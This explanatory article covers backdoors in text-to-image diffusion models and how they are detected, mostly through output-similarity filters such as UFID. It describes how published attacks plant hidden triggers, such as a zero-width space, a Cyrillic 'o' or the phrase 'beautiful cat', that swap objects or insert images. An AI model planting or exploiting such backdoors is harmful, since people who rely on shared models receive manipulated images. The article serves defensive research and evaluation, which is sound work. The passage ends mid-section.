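# Detecting backdoors in image generators from their outputs: similarity filters and where they fail

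## What a backdoor does to an image generator

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written request, the prompt. Many are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted in the model, that changes its output only when the input contains a particular signal, the trigger. The target is what the attacker wants to appear. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022) gives an example in which the model correctly draws boats on a lake when asked, but draws the singer Rick Astley if a Latin "o" in the prompt is replaced with the Cyrillic "o", which looks the same on screen.

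Most people can't afford to train a large image model, so they trust one that somebody else trained. They download it, often from a sharing site such as Hugging Face, or send prompts to a company's service. People who use a service never see the model itself, which is why some defenders can examine only the images it produces.

### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns by repairing damage. During training, developers take a picture $x_0$ and mix in random noise $\epsilon$. After $t$ steps of this the picture has become

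$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so that the picture fades and the noise takes over. A neural network receives the noisy picture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To draw something new, the program starts from pure noise, asks the network how much of it is noise, subtracts a portion, and repeats.

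The prompt steers this process at every step. In Stable Diffusion, the openly released model that most backdoor research uses, a text encoder first turns the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises their meaning. As Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, set out, the network then estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_\varnothing$), and the program exaggerates the difference:

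$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing), \quad s \ge 1$$

A larger $s$ makes the image follow the prompt more closely. All of this happens on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end.

A prompt such as "a dog on a beach" fits an enormous number of pictures. The starting noise determines what the prompt leaves open, such as the breed, the pose, the light and the position of the sea, so the same prompt with new noise gives a different picture. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which detects triggered requests, treats this variety as a sign that a request has no trigger. A backdoor can reduce the variety a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what the attacker wants the generator to produce.

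### The attacker's two aims

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) names two goals for a backdoored model. High utility means that the model does as well as an untouched one on clean requests, those without the trigger. High specificity means that it produces the target accurately on triggered requests.

Meeting the first goal makes a backdoor hard to notice, and attackers seem to do so fairly easily. Zhai and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion and measured each model's ordinary output with FID, a score for how much a batch of generated images differs from real ones (lower is better). The untouched model scored 12.97, and the backdoored ones scored between 12.75 and 13.44. A buyer who tests such a model on everyday prompts and likes the pictures therefore learns almost nothing about whether it is safe.

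A backdoor can also be harmless. Zhai and colleagues point out that a model's owner could plant one as a watermark, to prove later that a copy is theirs.

### Four visible effects

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, sort the known attacks by what happens to the picture.

The crudest effect is to make the generator return a fixed image. With VillanDiffusion, an attack from Chou and colleagues, a triggered request returns one set picture, such as a particular cat, whatever else the prompt asks for. Li and colleagues tested a version in which the word "latte" produces a picture of a hacker, even when the prompt is about books on a shelf. Fixed images are the easiest case to catch because the triggered outputs all look alike.

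Object swaps are subtler. BadT2I, the attack from Zhai and colleagues, turns a dog into a cat and leaves the rest of the scene alone, so a prompt for a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella gives a cat sitting in one. The swap also extends to words with related meanings. When asked for a puppy, a word absent from the backdoor's training examples, the model drew a kitten. EvilEdit, an attack from 2024, also swaps objects, and in Li and colleagues' tests it replaced a "beautiful cat" with a zebra. Personalisation attacks are named after the methods people use to teach a model one new face or belonging. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) made the words "beautiful car" produce one particular Chow Chow. They consider this more dangerous than swapping in a broad class, because a picture of a specific politician can do harm that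 a picture of "a person" cannot.

A patch backdoor inserts a small picture into an otherwise normal scene. BadT2I put a landscape, a letter M or a line-drawn smiling face in a square 128 pixels wide in the upper left corner. The square covers a sixteenth of a standard 512-by-512 image.

Style backdoors change how the whole picture looks but keep what it shows. Versions of BadT2I turn the output into a black-and-white photo, a watercolour or an oil painting. One of the two variants of Rickrolling, the attack from Struppek and colleagues, also fits here because it adds a single hidden attribute, such as a style, to the user's prompt. The other variant replaces the user's prompt with a hidden one, as with the boats and Rick Astley.

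*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), a benchmark that reimplements nine attacks, uses nearly the same list: fixed image, patch, object replacement, style and object addition, in which one dog becomes three or a zebra appears next to the dog. Lin, Zhou and colleagues created object addition by adapting existing attacks, to show that more types are possible; BlackMirror leaves it out. Their patch category also includes faint patterns that cover the whole image. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) has a coarser scheme, with targets that take over the entire image, part of the image or one object.

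The benchmark also measures how much of the image each attack affects. Lin and colleagues gave the generated images to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can answer questions about pictures. They asked it whether each image contained the target, and then whether it contained the other things in the prompt.

| Attack | Effect tested | Target appears | Rest of prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (hidden prompt) | dog to cat | 96.8% | 5.5% |
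| Personalisation, Textual Inversion version | dog to cat | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| Personalisation, DreamBooth version | dog to cat | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| EvilEdit | dog to cat | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | dog to cat | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| BadT2I | patch | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| Rickrolling (added attribute) | black and white | 96.3% | 65.9% |
| BadT2I | black and white | 91.3% | 90.7% |

The five dog-to-cat rows share a category but little else. Rickrolling's hidden prompt nearly always produces the cat but discards almost everything else the user asked for, so in practice the result is close to a fixed image, with only the noise left to vary the cat. BlackMirror groups Rickrolling with the early fixed-image attacks in its review of the field, but with object replacement in its tests. For anyone who hopes to detect a backdoor by comparing pictures, the last column probably matters more than the category,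 because the more of the prompt survives, the more triggered pictures can differ from one another.

The third column shows a different problem. If BadT2I's cat appears in only 40% of triggered images, many triggered requests produce an ordinary dog, and checking that image alone won't reveal the backdoor.

### Why classifiers are simpler

Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, models that assign each picture a label from a fixed list. A backdoored classifier might label any photo containing a certain coloured sticker as "cat". The target is one wrong label, so researchers can measure success by counting how often that label comes up.

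A generator has no fixed list of labels for a backdoor to target. Guan and colleagues note that the target may be one exact image, any image of a certain class, or a broad category such as erotic pictures. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) describes control over objects, attributes and artistic styles, which goes far beyond changing a label. Measuring a backdoor's success therefore requires judging whether the target is present, and judges disagree. Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier to do this and found that their dog-to-cat backdoor worked 65.8% of the time. Lin and colleagues, using a slightly later version of Stable Diffusion, got 40.3% with GPT-4o as the judge and 24.8% with a standard image classifier. The change of version may explain part of the difference from Zhai's figure, but it cannot explain the gap between Lin's two figures, which come from the same benchmark. Success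 rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking attacks.

### Kinds of trigger

Some models take no prompt and generate images from noise alone. Their trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, such as a grey box. In text-to-image models, the trigger is usually in the prompt.

The simplest kind of trigger is a rare string that nobody types by accident. One of the ten triggers that Chou and colleagues tried was "mignneko", and it worked well for both of the attacker's aims. Another kind is a character that the reader cannot see or cannot tell apart from a normal one. BadT2I's main trigger is a zero-width space, which is invisible on the screen but is still processed by the text encoder. Rickrolling uses a Cyrillic "o", which looks like the Latin letter. Users are unlikely to type either character themselves, but Struppek and colleagues suggest that a malicious tool that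 offers to improve people's prompts could insert them.

Ordinary phrases can also be triggers, and a user could type one by chance. Zhai and colleagues tested "I love diffusion". In their first version, the patch also appeared when the prompt contained only some of those words, which could reveal the backdoor. A second version reacted only to the full phrase at the start of the prompt. EvilEdit's "beautiful cat" is even less conspicuous because it reads as part of the description. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the meaning of a whole sentence as the trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user phrases it.

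The older triggers are still the usual test cases. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) still includes the zero-width space, the sentence "I like this photo.", "beautiful cat" and the Cyrillic "o", alongside newer ones such as "cool car". The models have changed more, and now include Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5.

Researchers made all of these backdoors for experiments. Struppek and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a popular model, tampers with it and shares the result under a misleading address, but they present this as a potential threat, not a case they observed. The experiments show that such backdoors work but provide no evidence of how many, if any, circulate among real users.

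### Counting a detector's mistakes

Input-level detection means deciding, for each single request, whether it has set off a backdoor. Li and colleagues test detectors on 200 prompts per attack, half of them triggered. Suppose that a detector produces these (invented) counts on such a set:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 triggered requests | 80 | 20 |
| 100 clean requests | 30 | 70 |

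Precision is the share of flagged requests that are triggered, here 80 out of 110, or 73%. Recall is the share of triggered requests that the detector flags, here 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, here 76%. It falls sharply if either one is low. The false positive rate is the share of clean requests that the detector flags, here 30%.

Half the requests in this set are triggered, so a detector that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. An F1 in the sixties on such a test therefore doesn't show that a detector works. Precision also depends on the share of requests that are triggered. If only one in a hundred were, the detector in the table would raise 2,970 false alarms for every 80 correct ones. Its precision would drop below 3%, while its recall and false positive rate would not change.

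All four measures assume a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm. AUROC, which some papers call AUC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered request scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. If three triggered requests score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the triggered request scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists for that test set, but the defender still has to find it, usually without knowing which attack to expect.

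## Why some defenders can check only the outputs

Which detector a defender can use depends on how much of the model they can see. With white-box access, they can read the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and the signals that pass through the network while it generates an image. With black-box access, they can see only the model's inputs and outputs.

### Who can see what

A company that buys pictures for its online shop from a paid image service usually can't see the model's weights or internal signals, because the provider treats the weights as a trade secret and keeps the signals private too. Even the provider may not have the original training data. *Backdoor Sentinel* describes a provider that downloads a model from a public site, trains it further on private data and sells access to the result, without knowing that the downloaded model contained a backdoor.

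A user who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine, record any signal and alter any part. They usually lack the training data, so they cannot search it for the examples that planted the backdoor. Only service customers are confined to the outputs, though Guan and colleagues group them with downloaders. A downloader may still prefer an output check because it is simple.

Only some platforms that offer other people's models have the weights. A site that stores model files, such as Hugging Face, has them, but a platform that passes requests on to many companies' models, such as OpenRouter, sees little more than a customer does.

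| Defender | Prompt and image | Internal signals | Weights | Original training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a paid service | yes | no | no | no |
| Platform that passes on requests | yes | only if the provider agrees | no | no |
| User or company running downloaded weights | yes | yes | yes | usually no |
| Original developer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The customer in the first row has the request and the image, and can send more requests. A single image is often weak evidence of a backdoor, since clean models also make mistakes. The only experiment the customer can run is to ask again with a changed prompt, which is how UFID, the similarity filter from Guan and colleagues, works.

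### What white-box detectors read

In Stable Diffusion, words steer the picture through a mechanism called cross-attention. At each position in the image the network gives every word a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. One word's shares, laid out over the picture, form its attention map. The map for "glasses" is normally strongest where the glasses are. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *T2IShield* (2024), noticed that a trigger makes the other words' maps resemble its own, and they suggest that it must suppress those words to force its target into the picture. Their simpler test takes the maps $M^{(i)}$ of all $L$ words and measures how far they lie, on average, from the mean map $\bar M$:

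$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\rVert_F$$

If $F$ falls below 2.5, the maps are suspiciously alike and the test flags the request. A second test uses a classifier, which the team trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered requests, to analyze how the maps vary together. Both tests need maps that exist only inside the running network, and an image service doesn't send those to its customers.

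NaviT2I reads neuron activations, the numbers that the network's units produce as they process a request. Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025), blank out the prompt's words one at a time, skipping very common ones such as "the", and record how much the activations change. For word $k$ they divide this change, $\delta_k$, by the distance $D_k$ that the prompt's embedding has moved:

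$$V_k = \frac{\delta_k}{D_k}$$

A trigger tends to have a far larger $V_k$ than its neighbours. The final score is the largest $V_k$ divided by the mean of the others, leaving out the top quarter. NaviT2I runs only the first denoising step, because the early steps largely determine what the picture will show. In tests that switched prompts partway through a run, the finished image followed the earlier prompt, even if that prompt was used for fewer steps. A customer can also delete words from a prompt, but will see only the effect on the finished picture.

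SET, the detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, interferes with the network to see how it reacts. If $S$ holds the attention scores and $V$ the information that the words carry, the normal cross-attention response is $\mathrm{softmax}(S)V$. SET multiplies the scores by a factor $\lambda$:

$$R^{\lambda} = \mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

A large $\lambda$ concentrates attention on the highest-scoring words, and a small one spreads it more evenly. SET tries five values of $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 20 during the first five denoising steps and records how far the model's response shifts from normal. Triggered requests produce different shifts from clean ones, but whether the shifts are larger or smaller depends on the attack. SET therefore learns the normal range of shifts from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any request that falls outside it. To use SET, a defender must be able to change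 the calculation while it runs as well as read the internal signals, and no ordinary image service allows that.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* also starts from clean behaviour, but follows the whole course of denoising. At every step, its detector, NDDL, summarises the attention maps, the unfinished image and the predicted noise. A small model, trained only on clean runs, predicts the next summary from the current one. NDDL averages the prediction errors over short windows of steps and flags the request if the highest average exceeds a threshold. Against BadT2I, no single signal gave an accuracy above 64% (guessing gives 50%), but the three together reached 99%. A customer who receives only the finished image has no access to these signals and so cannot use NDDL.

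### Signals that do not carry over

Even a defender with white-box access may not have a detector that works on the model. Older versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy picture in stages and then enlarges it again. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a diffusion transformer, which treats the picture as a sequence of small patches. Zhai and colleagues report that T2IShield needs the U-Net's attention maps and so cannot run on the newer design. SET's standard settings also specify particular U-Net layers, so a defender would at least have to choose new layers to use it on a diffusion transformer.

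NaviT2I runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5, with mixed results. Its AUROC stayed at 0.999 against the Rickrolling variant that substitutes a hidden prompt, but fell from 0.998 to 0.828 against the variant that adds an attribute. NDDL's accuracy against Rickrolling was 98.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 91.2% on 3.5. An output check avoids the compatibility problem because every generator returns an image, but it can still fail on a new model. UFID did no better than chance against the hidden-prompt variant on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to that model's sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

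A signal that works against one attack may also not work against another. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests, the DreamBooth version of the personalisation attack disturbed the noise predictions mainly in the middle and later steps. NaviT2I, which uses only the first step, had an AUROC of 0.658 against it. Zhai and colleagues had reported 0.998 for NaviT2I against a personalisation attack, but they kept only triggered prompts on which the backdoor had worked, which may explain some of the gap.

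### A contract for the noise

*Backdoor Sentinel* proposes an arrangement between white-box and black-box, which it calls grey-box. An auditor, such as a government agency or a platform that passes on requests, signs a contract with the provider. The provider keeps its weights secret but hands over the noise that the model predicted at each step, along with 500 clean samples. The auditor then measures how much the prediction changes from one step to the next:

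$$\mathrm{TNC}_t = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

Here $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the predicted noise at step $t$, and MSE is the mean squared difference. This quantity stays stable on clean requests, but a trigger makes it jump at certain steps. The auditor uses clean samples to compute its mean and standard deviation at each step, then flags a request if the value at any inspected step exceeds that step's mean by more than a set number of standard deviations, between 2.5 and 6 depending on the step.

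The model produces these predictions anyway, so recording them takes almost no extra work, and the auditor doesn't need repeated images. But an ordinary customer has no such contract. The arrangement also relies on the provider's honesty, since a provider that had planted the backdoor itself could falsify the logs. It suits a company that has deployed a backdoored model by accident, which is the case *Backdoor Sentinel* addresses.

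### Checking a model, checking a request, repairing a model

People use "backdoor detection" for two jobs. One is deciding whether a model contains a backdoor before using it. Guan and colleagues give Elijah, a 2023 method, as an example. This is difficult for text-to-image models because the tester doesn't know the trigger, which could be any of an enormous number of words and phrases. A buyer who can see only outputs would have to type the trigger by luck to find the backdoor.

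The other job is to judge a single request, as UFID, BlackMirror and the detectors described above all do. This is easier in one respect, because any trigger is already in the request. Guan and colleagues compare their filter to a firewall, which returns the image if the request passes and blocks it otherwise. A confirmed alarm also shows that the model has a backdoor, because a triggered request can succeed only if there is one. A lack of alarms is much weaker evidence that the model is clean, since a filter could run for a year without an alarm because nobody had used the trigger.

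Repair is a separate task that requires the model's weights. T2IShield's repair stage begins by finding the trigger. Wang and colleagues cut a suspicious prompt in half, generate an image from each half and keep the half whose image still resembles the original. They repeat this until one word remains. The search uses only prompts and images, so a customer could do it too. Wang and colleagues note that it could serve as a detector on its own but consider it too slow. Once they have the trigger, they edit the weights so that it has the same effect as an empty prompt. The better of two editing methods reduced the backdoors' success rate from 97% to 1%.

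Such edits can damage the model when the trigger consists of ordinary words. *Backdoor Sentinel* tested one editing method on an EvilEdit backdoor that turns a "beautiful dog" into a zebra. The backdoor almost stopped working, but the model's FID on clean prompts rose from 36 to 112 (lower is better). The edit had erased the phrase without restoring its proper meaning. *Backdoor Sentinel*'s own repair retrains the model only at the denoising steps the auditor marked as abnormal, guided by images from a trusted clean model. Across four attacks, this repair cut the average attack success rate from 85% to 1.5% and hardly changed the average FID on clean prompts.

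After an alarm, a customer can only discard the image, complain to the provider or switch providers. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that filtering requests leaves the backdoor in the model, so any triggered request that the filter misses will still activate it.

### What an output check still needs

Black-box defenders need less access than other defenders, but the service must still accept several nearly identical requests and generate a new image for each. The same model should also generate every image, since an old alarm threshold may become useless if the provider replaces the model without notice.

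Most methods also need some prompts that the defender knows are clean, to learn how the model normally behaves. UFID uses 20 by default, and Guan and colleagues leave removing this requirement to future work. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't be certain that a prompt is clean. Everyday captions will nearly always work if the trigger is an invisible character or a nonsense word, but they are less safe if it is an ordinary phrase like "beautiful cat". For BlackMirror, Li and colleagues instead assume that the defender knows which types of backdoor exist, but not which one, if any, the model has.

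The largest cost is the extra images. UFID makes four altered copies of each request by default, so a customer who pays by the image pays for five to get one. BlackMirror also generates five images from altered prompts to verify a suspected backdoor. Zhai and colleagues timed UFID at 33 seconds per request on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, against 7.4 seconds for T2IShield and 1.2 for NaviT2I, and they argue that such delays rule out real-time use. Guan and colleagues, who used a server with four A100 data-centre cards, call the delay acceptable. Both can be right, because a provider with enough hardware can shorten the wait by generating the copies in parallel, though the customer still pays for all five images.

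## How a similarity filter scores one request

UFID generates the picture a user asked for, then generates a few more from altered versions of the same request and measures how alike all the pictures are. If they are too alike, it blocks the request. Otherwise it returns the original picture and discards the rest. The filter relies on this measurement alone and doesn't look for any particular trigger or target.

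### Altering the request

Suppose a user types "a boat on a lake, oil painting". UFID makes four copies of the prompt and appends a random phrase to each. Guan and colleagues draw the phrases from a large pool of unrelated ones, such as "Iron Man" and "Kitchen Dish Washer". A small edit like this, made to see how the output changes, is called a perturbation.

UFID adds words to the user's prompt without changing the original words, so any trigger is still there. With an ordinary model, the added words tend to change the picture, so one picture may have Iron Man in the boat and another a dishwasher on the shore. But if the user's prompt contains the trigger of a fixed-image backdoor, the added words should make no difference, and every picture should show the attacker's cat.

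A model that generates images from noise alone has no prompt to extend. For these models UFID changes the starting noise $x$ instead:

$$x^{(j)} = x + \alpha\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \alpha = 0.01$$

Here $\epsilon_j$ is random noise drawn separately for each copy. The weight $\alpha$ is small so that this noise doesn't hide a trigger pattern. The first version of the method, from 2024, added the noise at full strength.

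With either kind of model, the filter then has five images to compare, one from the original request and four from the altered copies.

### From five pictures to one number

UFID passes each image through an encoder, a model that turns it into an embedding. Images with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would work badly, because two photos of the same dog from different angles differ at almost every pixel. The default encoder is a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, and it places images and texts in the same embedding space.

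UFID then measures the angle between every two embeddings. For embeddings $a$ and $b$, the cosine similarity is

$$S(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two image embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Image 1 comes from the user's prompt, and images 2 to 5 come from altered copies of that prompt. The five images make ten pairs. The table gives invented similarities for these pairs, both for a clean request and for one that triggers a fixed-image backdoor.

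| Pair of images | Clean request | Triggered request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 5.65 | 9.59 |
| Mean | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The filter has to reduce the ten numbers to one. Guan and colleagues treat the images as the points of a graph, a network in which a line joins every two points, and give each line the similarity of its two images as a weight. They borrow a measure from graph theory, density, and define the graph density score as

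$$DS = \frac{\sum_{m<n} S(e_m, e_n)}{\lvert M\rvert\,(\lvert M\rvert-1)}$$

where $e_m$ is the embedding of image $m$ and the sum covers each pair once. If $DS$ is greater than a threshold $\tau$, UFID flags the request.

The score is meant to be an average of the similarities, but its denominator isn't quite right for an average. This matters when the filter compares the score with the threshold.

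### Setting the threshold

To set $\tau$, the defender has the model draw one image for each of the 20 clean prompts. UFID embeds the images, calculates each one's mean similarity to all the others, and takes the largest of these means:

$$\tau = \max_i \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} S(e_i,e_j)$$

Suppose there are only three clean images, with similarities of 0.5 between A and B, 0.6 between A and C, and 0.7 between B and C. The mean similarity to the other two images is 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.65 for C, so the threshold is 0.65, the highest of the three. In the example above, the clean request has a mean of 0.57 and passes, while the triggered one has a mean of 0.96 and is flagged.

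The rule takes little computation and requires no example of an attack. The defender generates 20 images once, as many as the extra images the filter generates for five requests. But those 20 images come from separate prompts, whereas the five images in a test all come from variations on one prompt. The test images therefore have more in common to begin with, which is one source of false alarms.

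Guan and colleagues found that adding clean prompts gradually raised the threshold and made the filter's performance steadier, but a very large number made performance slightly worse. They suggest that the extra samples add noise. A simpler explanation is that the rule takes a maximum, which tends to rise as more values are included. One clean image that happens to resemble all the others is enough to raise the threshold, and every increase lets more triggered requests through. A defender could avoid this by using, say, the 95th percentile of the means, although with only 20 images that would be almost the same as the maximum.

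### A mismatch in the published formula

The threshold is a plain mean of similarities, but the graph density score, as printed, is not. Among $B$ images there are $B(B-1)/2$ pairs, so the mean similarity is

$$\bar S = \frac{2}{B(B-1)}\sum_{m<n} S(e_m,e_n)$$

The printed formula lacks a factor of 2. Its denominator is the usual one for a directed graph, where each pair counts twice, but the sum counts each pair only once.

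It is also unclear what $\lvert M\rvert$ stands for. In describing the altered copies, Guan and colleagues use it for the number of copies, which is four, and say that the model generates $\lvert M\rvert+1$ images. In describing the graph, they use it for the number of images. The two readings give different scores for the example requests:

| The sum divided by | Clean request | Triggered request | Outcome with a threshold of 0.65 |
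|---|---|---|---|
| 10, the number of pairs | 0.57 | 0.96 | catches the triggered request |
| 12, if the formula counts the four copies | 0.47 | 0.80 | catches the triggered request |
| 20, if it counts all five images | 0.28 | 0.48 | misses the triggered request |

If the formula counts all five images, the score can never exceed 0.5, even when the images are identical, so a filter with a threshold of 0.65 would never raise an alarm. If it counts the four copies, the filter still works, but it raises an alarm only when the mean similarity is above 0.78, so it would miss many backdoors whose images are similar but not nearly identical.

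Dividing every score by the same number doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Precision and recall do depend on the threshold, but the published figures are far too good for a filter that never raises an alarm, so the experiments probably put the score and the threshold on the same scale. A filter built from the formula should use the plain mean for both.

### Which encoder to use

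Guan and colleagues tried nine encoders from three families. Two were trained to classify the photos in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Four were versions of CLIP, and three were versions of DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels or captions.

The table gives each family's range of AUROCs against three backdoors. The first is a version of TrojDiff, a 2023 attack on noise-only models. The researchers planted it in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes, and its trigger makes the model draw horses. The other two are in Stable Diffusion models tested on captions for pictures of Pokémon. VillanDiffusion's target is the fixed cat, and Rickrolling's hidden prompt is for a drawing of a bird with blue eyes.

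| Encoders | TrojDiff, horses | VillanDiffusion, fixed cat | Rickrolling, hidden prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.98–0.99 | 0.64–0.68 | 0.66–0.68 |
| CLIP | 0.88–0.97 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.89–0.94 |
| DINOv2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.84–0.87 |

The ImageNet encoders are excellent on small photos but poor on Pokémon. The poor result is surprising because VillanDiffusion's target, a fixed cat image, ought to be the easiest to catch. The triggered pictures are almost identical under any encoder, so the problem is presumably with the clean ones. An encoder trained to distinguish photographed objects may give all cartoon creatures similar embeddings, which would make the clean pictures look alike too. Guan and colleagues attribute CLIP's steadier results to its broad training. A larger encoder is not necessarily better. Against VillanDiffusion, CLIP's large vision transformer had the lowest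 AUROC in the CLIP family, 0.90, while the smaller default transformer reached 0.94.

A defender who can't rely on a pretrained encoder can use the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of matching small regions in two images and needs no training. With this index, UFID's AUROC was 1.00 against a version of TrojDiff that returns one picture of Mickey Mouse, 0.98 against one that draws handwritten sevens, and 0.84 against the one that draws horses. The default CLIP encoder reached 0.97 on the horses. The index matches regions by position, so it works well on sevens, which all have roughly the same shape in the same place, but it can miss the similarity between two horses facing opposite ways.

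### Good scores, poor thresholds

The encoder tests also give a reason for caution about the threshold. Against the Mickey Mouse backdoor, UFID with the default encoder had an AUROC of 1.00, a precision of 90% and a recall of 87%. Under the usual definitions, these figures can't all be right, because no threshold would put both precision and recall at or below 90% when the AUROC is 1.00. An AUROC of 1.00 means that practically every triggered request scored higher than every clean one. A threshold that is too high would then miss some triggered requests but raise no false alarms, so precision would be 100%. If the threshold were too low, it would raise false alarms but miss no triggered requests, so recall would be 100%.

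Guan and colleagues probably calculated precision and recall separately for triggered and clean requests, then averaged the results. They tested 1,000 clean noises and the same noises with the trigger blended in. Averaging this way would give the published figures if the filter classified one class perfectly and got 26% of the other wrong. For example, if it flagged all 1,000 triggered requests and 260 clean ones, precision would be 79% for the triggered class and 100% for the clean class, which averages 90%. Recall would be 100% and 74%, which averages 87%. The averages would be the same if the filter had passed every clean request and missed 260 triggered ones, so they can't be used to tell which mistake the filter made.

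The gap is wider with the largest DINOv2 encoder. The AUROC is still 1.00, but precision is 80% and recall is 68%. By the same arithmetic, the filter misclassified 64% of one class. The scores separated the two classes almost perfectly, but the rule based on 20 clean images put the threshold in the wrong place. For a defender who has to block or return each picture, that error matters more than the AUROC. It also occurred on the simplest kind of backdoor, a single fixed picture.

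### How many copies

More copies make the score less dependent on luck. One copy gives only one pair, and two clean pictures can resemble each other by chance. Two copies give three pairs, four give ten and eight give 36. Because each image appears in several pairs, the pairs are not independent, and the benefit grows more slowly than the number of pairs.

When Guan and colleagues varied the number of copies, the results steadied at about four for all the attacks they tried, and they chose that number as a compromise between accuracy and time. Most of those attacks produce a fixed image or a narrow class of images. A backdoor that allows more varied images might take more copies to detect, or might escape detection with any number of copies.

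Changing the poisoning rate (the share of training examples that the attacker had altered) or the image size made little difference. The filter worked at every poisoning rate from 5% to 30%, and became steadier as the rate rose. Performance stayed the same when the researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels across to 64, 128 and 256. This is weak evidence about high-resolution images, because enlarging a picture adds no detail.

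### What the extra images cost in time

On the CIFAR-10 model, Guan and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 seconds per request without the filter. Generating the altered copies raised this to 1.56 seconds, and embedding and comparing the images raised it to 2.10. Generating five times as many images took less than twice as long, presumably because the graphics card could process many of these small images at once.

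If a full-sized Stable Diffusion image takes 50 denoising steps, generating four more copies adds 200 steps to every request. Modern samplers (the procedures that remove the noise) can work with about 25 steps per image, and the researchers found the delay acceptable at every setting from 10 to 75 steps. A faster sampler shortens the wait, but it speeds up the user's own image equally, so the filter still multiplies the work by five.

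UFID compares every image with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of images. Li and colleagues object to this, but at the default setting the ten comparisons between short lists of numbers take almost no time compared with generating the five images. Even 20 images would make only 190 pairs. Li and colleagues themselves say that image generation accounts for most of the computation in both UFID and BlackMirror, so making a similarity filter much faster requires generating fewer images.

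### Applying the idea to a whole model

Similarity can also help decide whether a model contains a backdoor before anyone uses it. *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) does this for models that start from noise and take no prompt. The defender has no suspicious request to examine, so the method searches for a noise pattern that makes the model's pictures alike, on the theory that an attacker's trigger does the same.

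The search begins with a random pattern. Diff-Cleanse adds it to a batch of different starting noises, 100 of them for a CIFAR-10 model, and generates an image from each. It embeds the images with CLIP and calculates

$$\ell_s = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} S(z_i,z_j)$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $N$ is the number of images. This quantity is zero when all the embeddings point the same way. Diff-Cleanse adjusts the pattern to reduce it, generates a new batch, and repeats this up to 100 times.

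This search is unreliable on its own because clean models also have patterns that make their pictures alike. Those pictures, however, are usually meaningless to a person, such as plain black images or random static. Diff-Cleanse therefore adds a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how varied an image's pixel values are. A black image has very low entropy and static has very high entropy, so the penalty steers the search towards patterns that produce recognisable pictures. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, removing the penalty reduced the method's accuracy at telling clean models from backdoored ones from 97% to 51% for VillanDiffusion, which is no better than guessing, and from 100% to 75% for TrojDiff.

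After each round, the method asks whether enough of the pictures are alike. Its measure is the Max Similarity Cluster Ratio:

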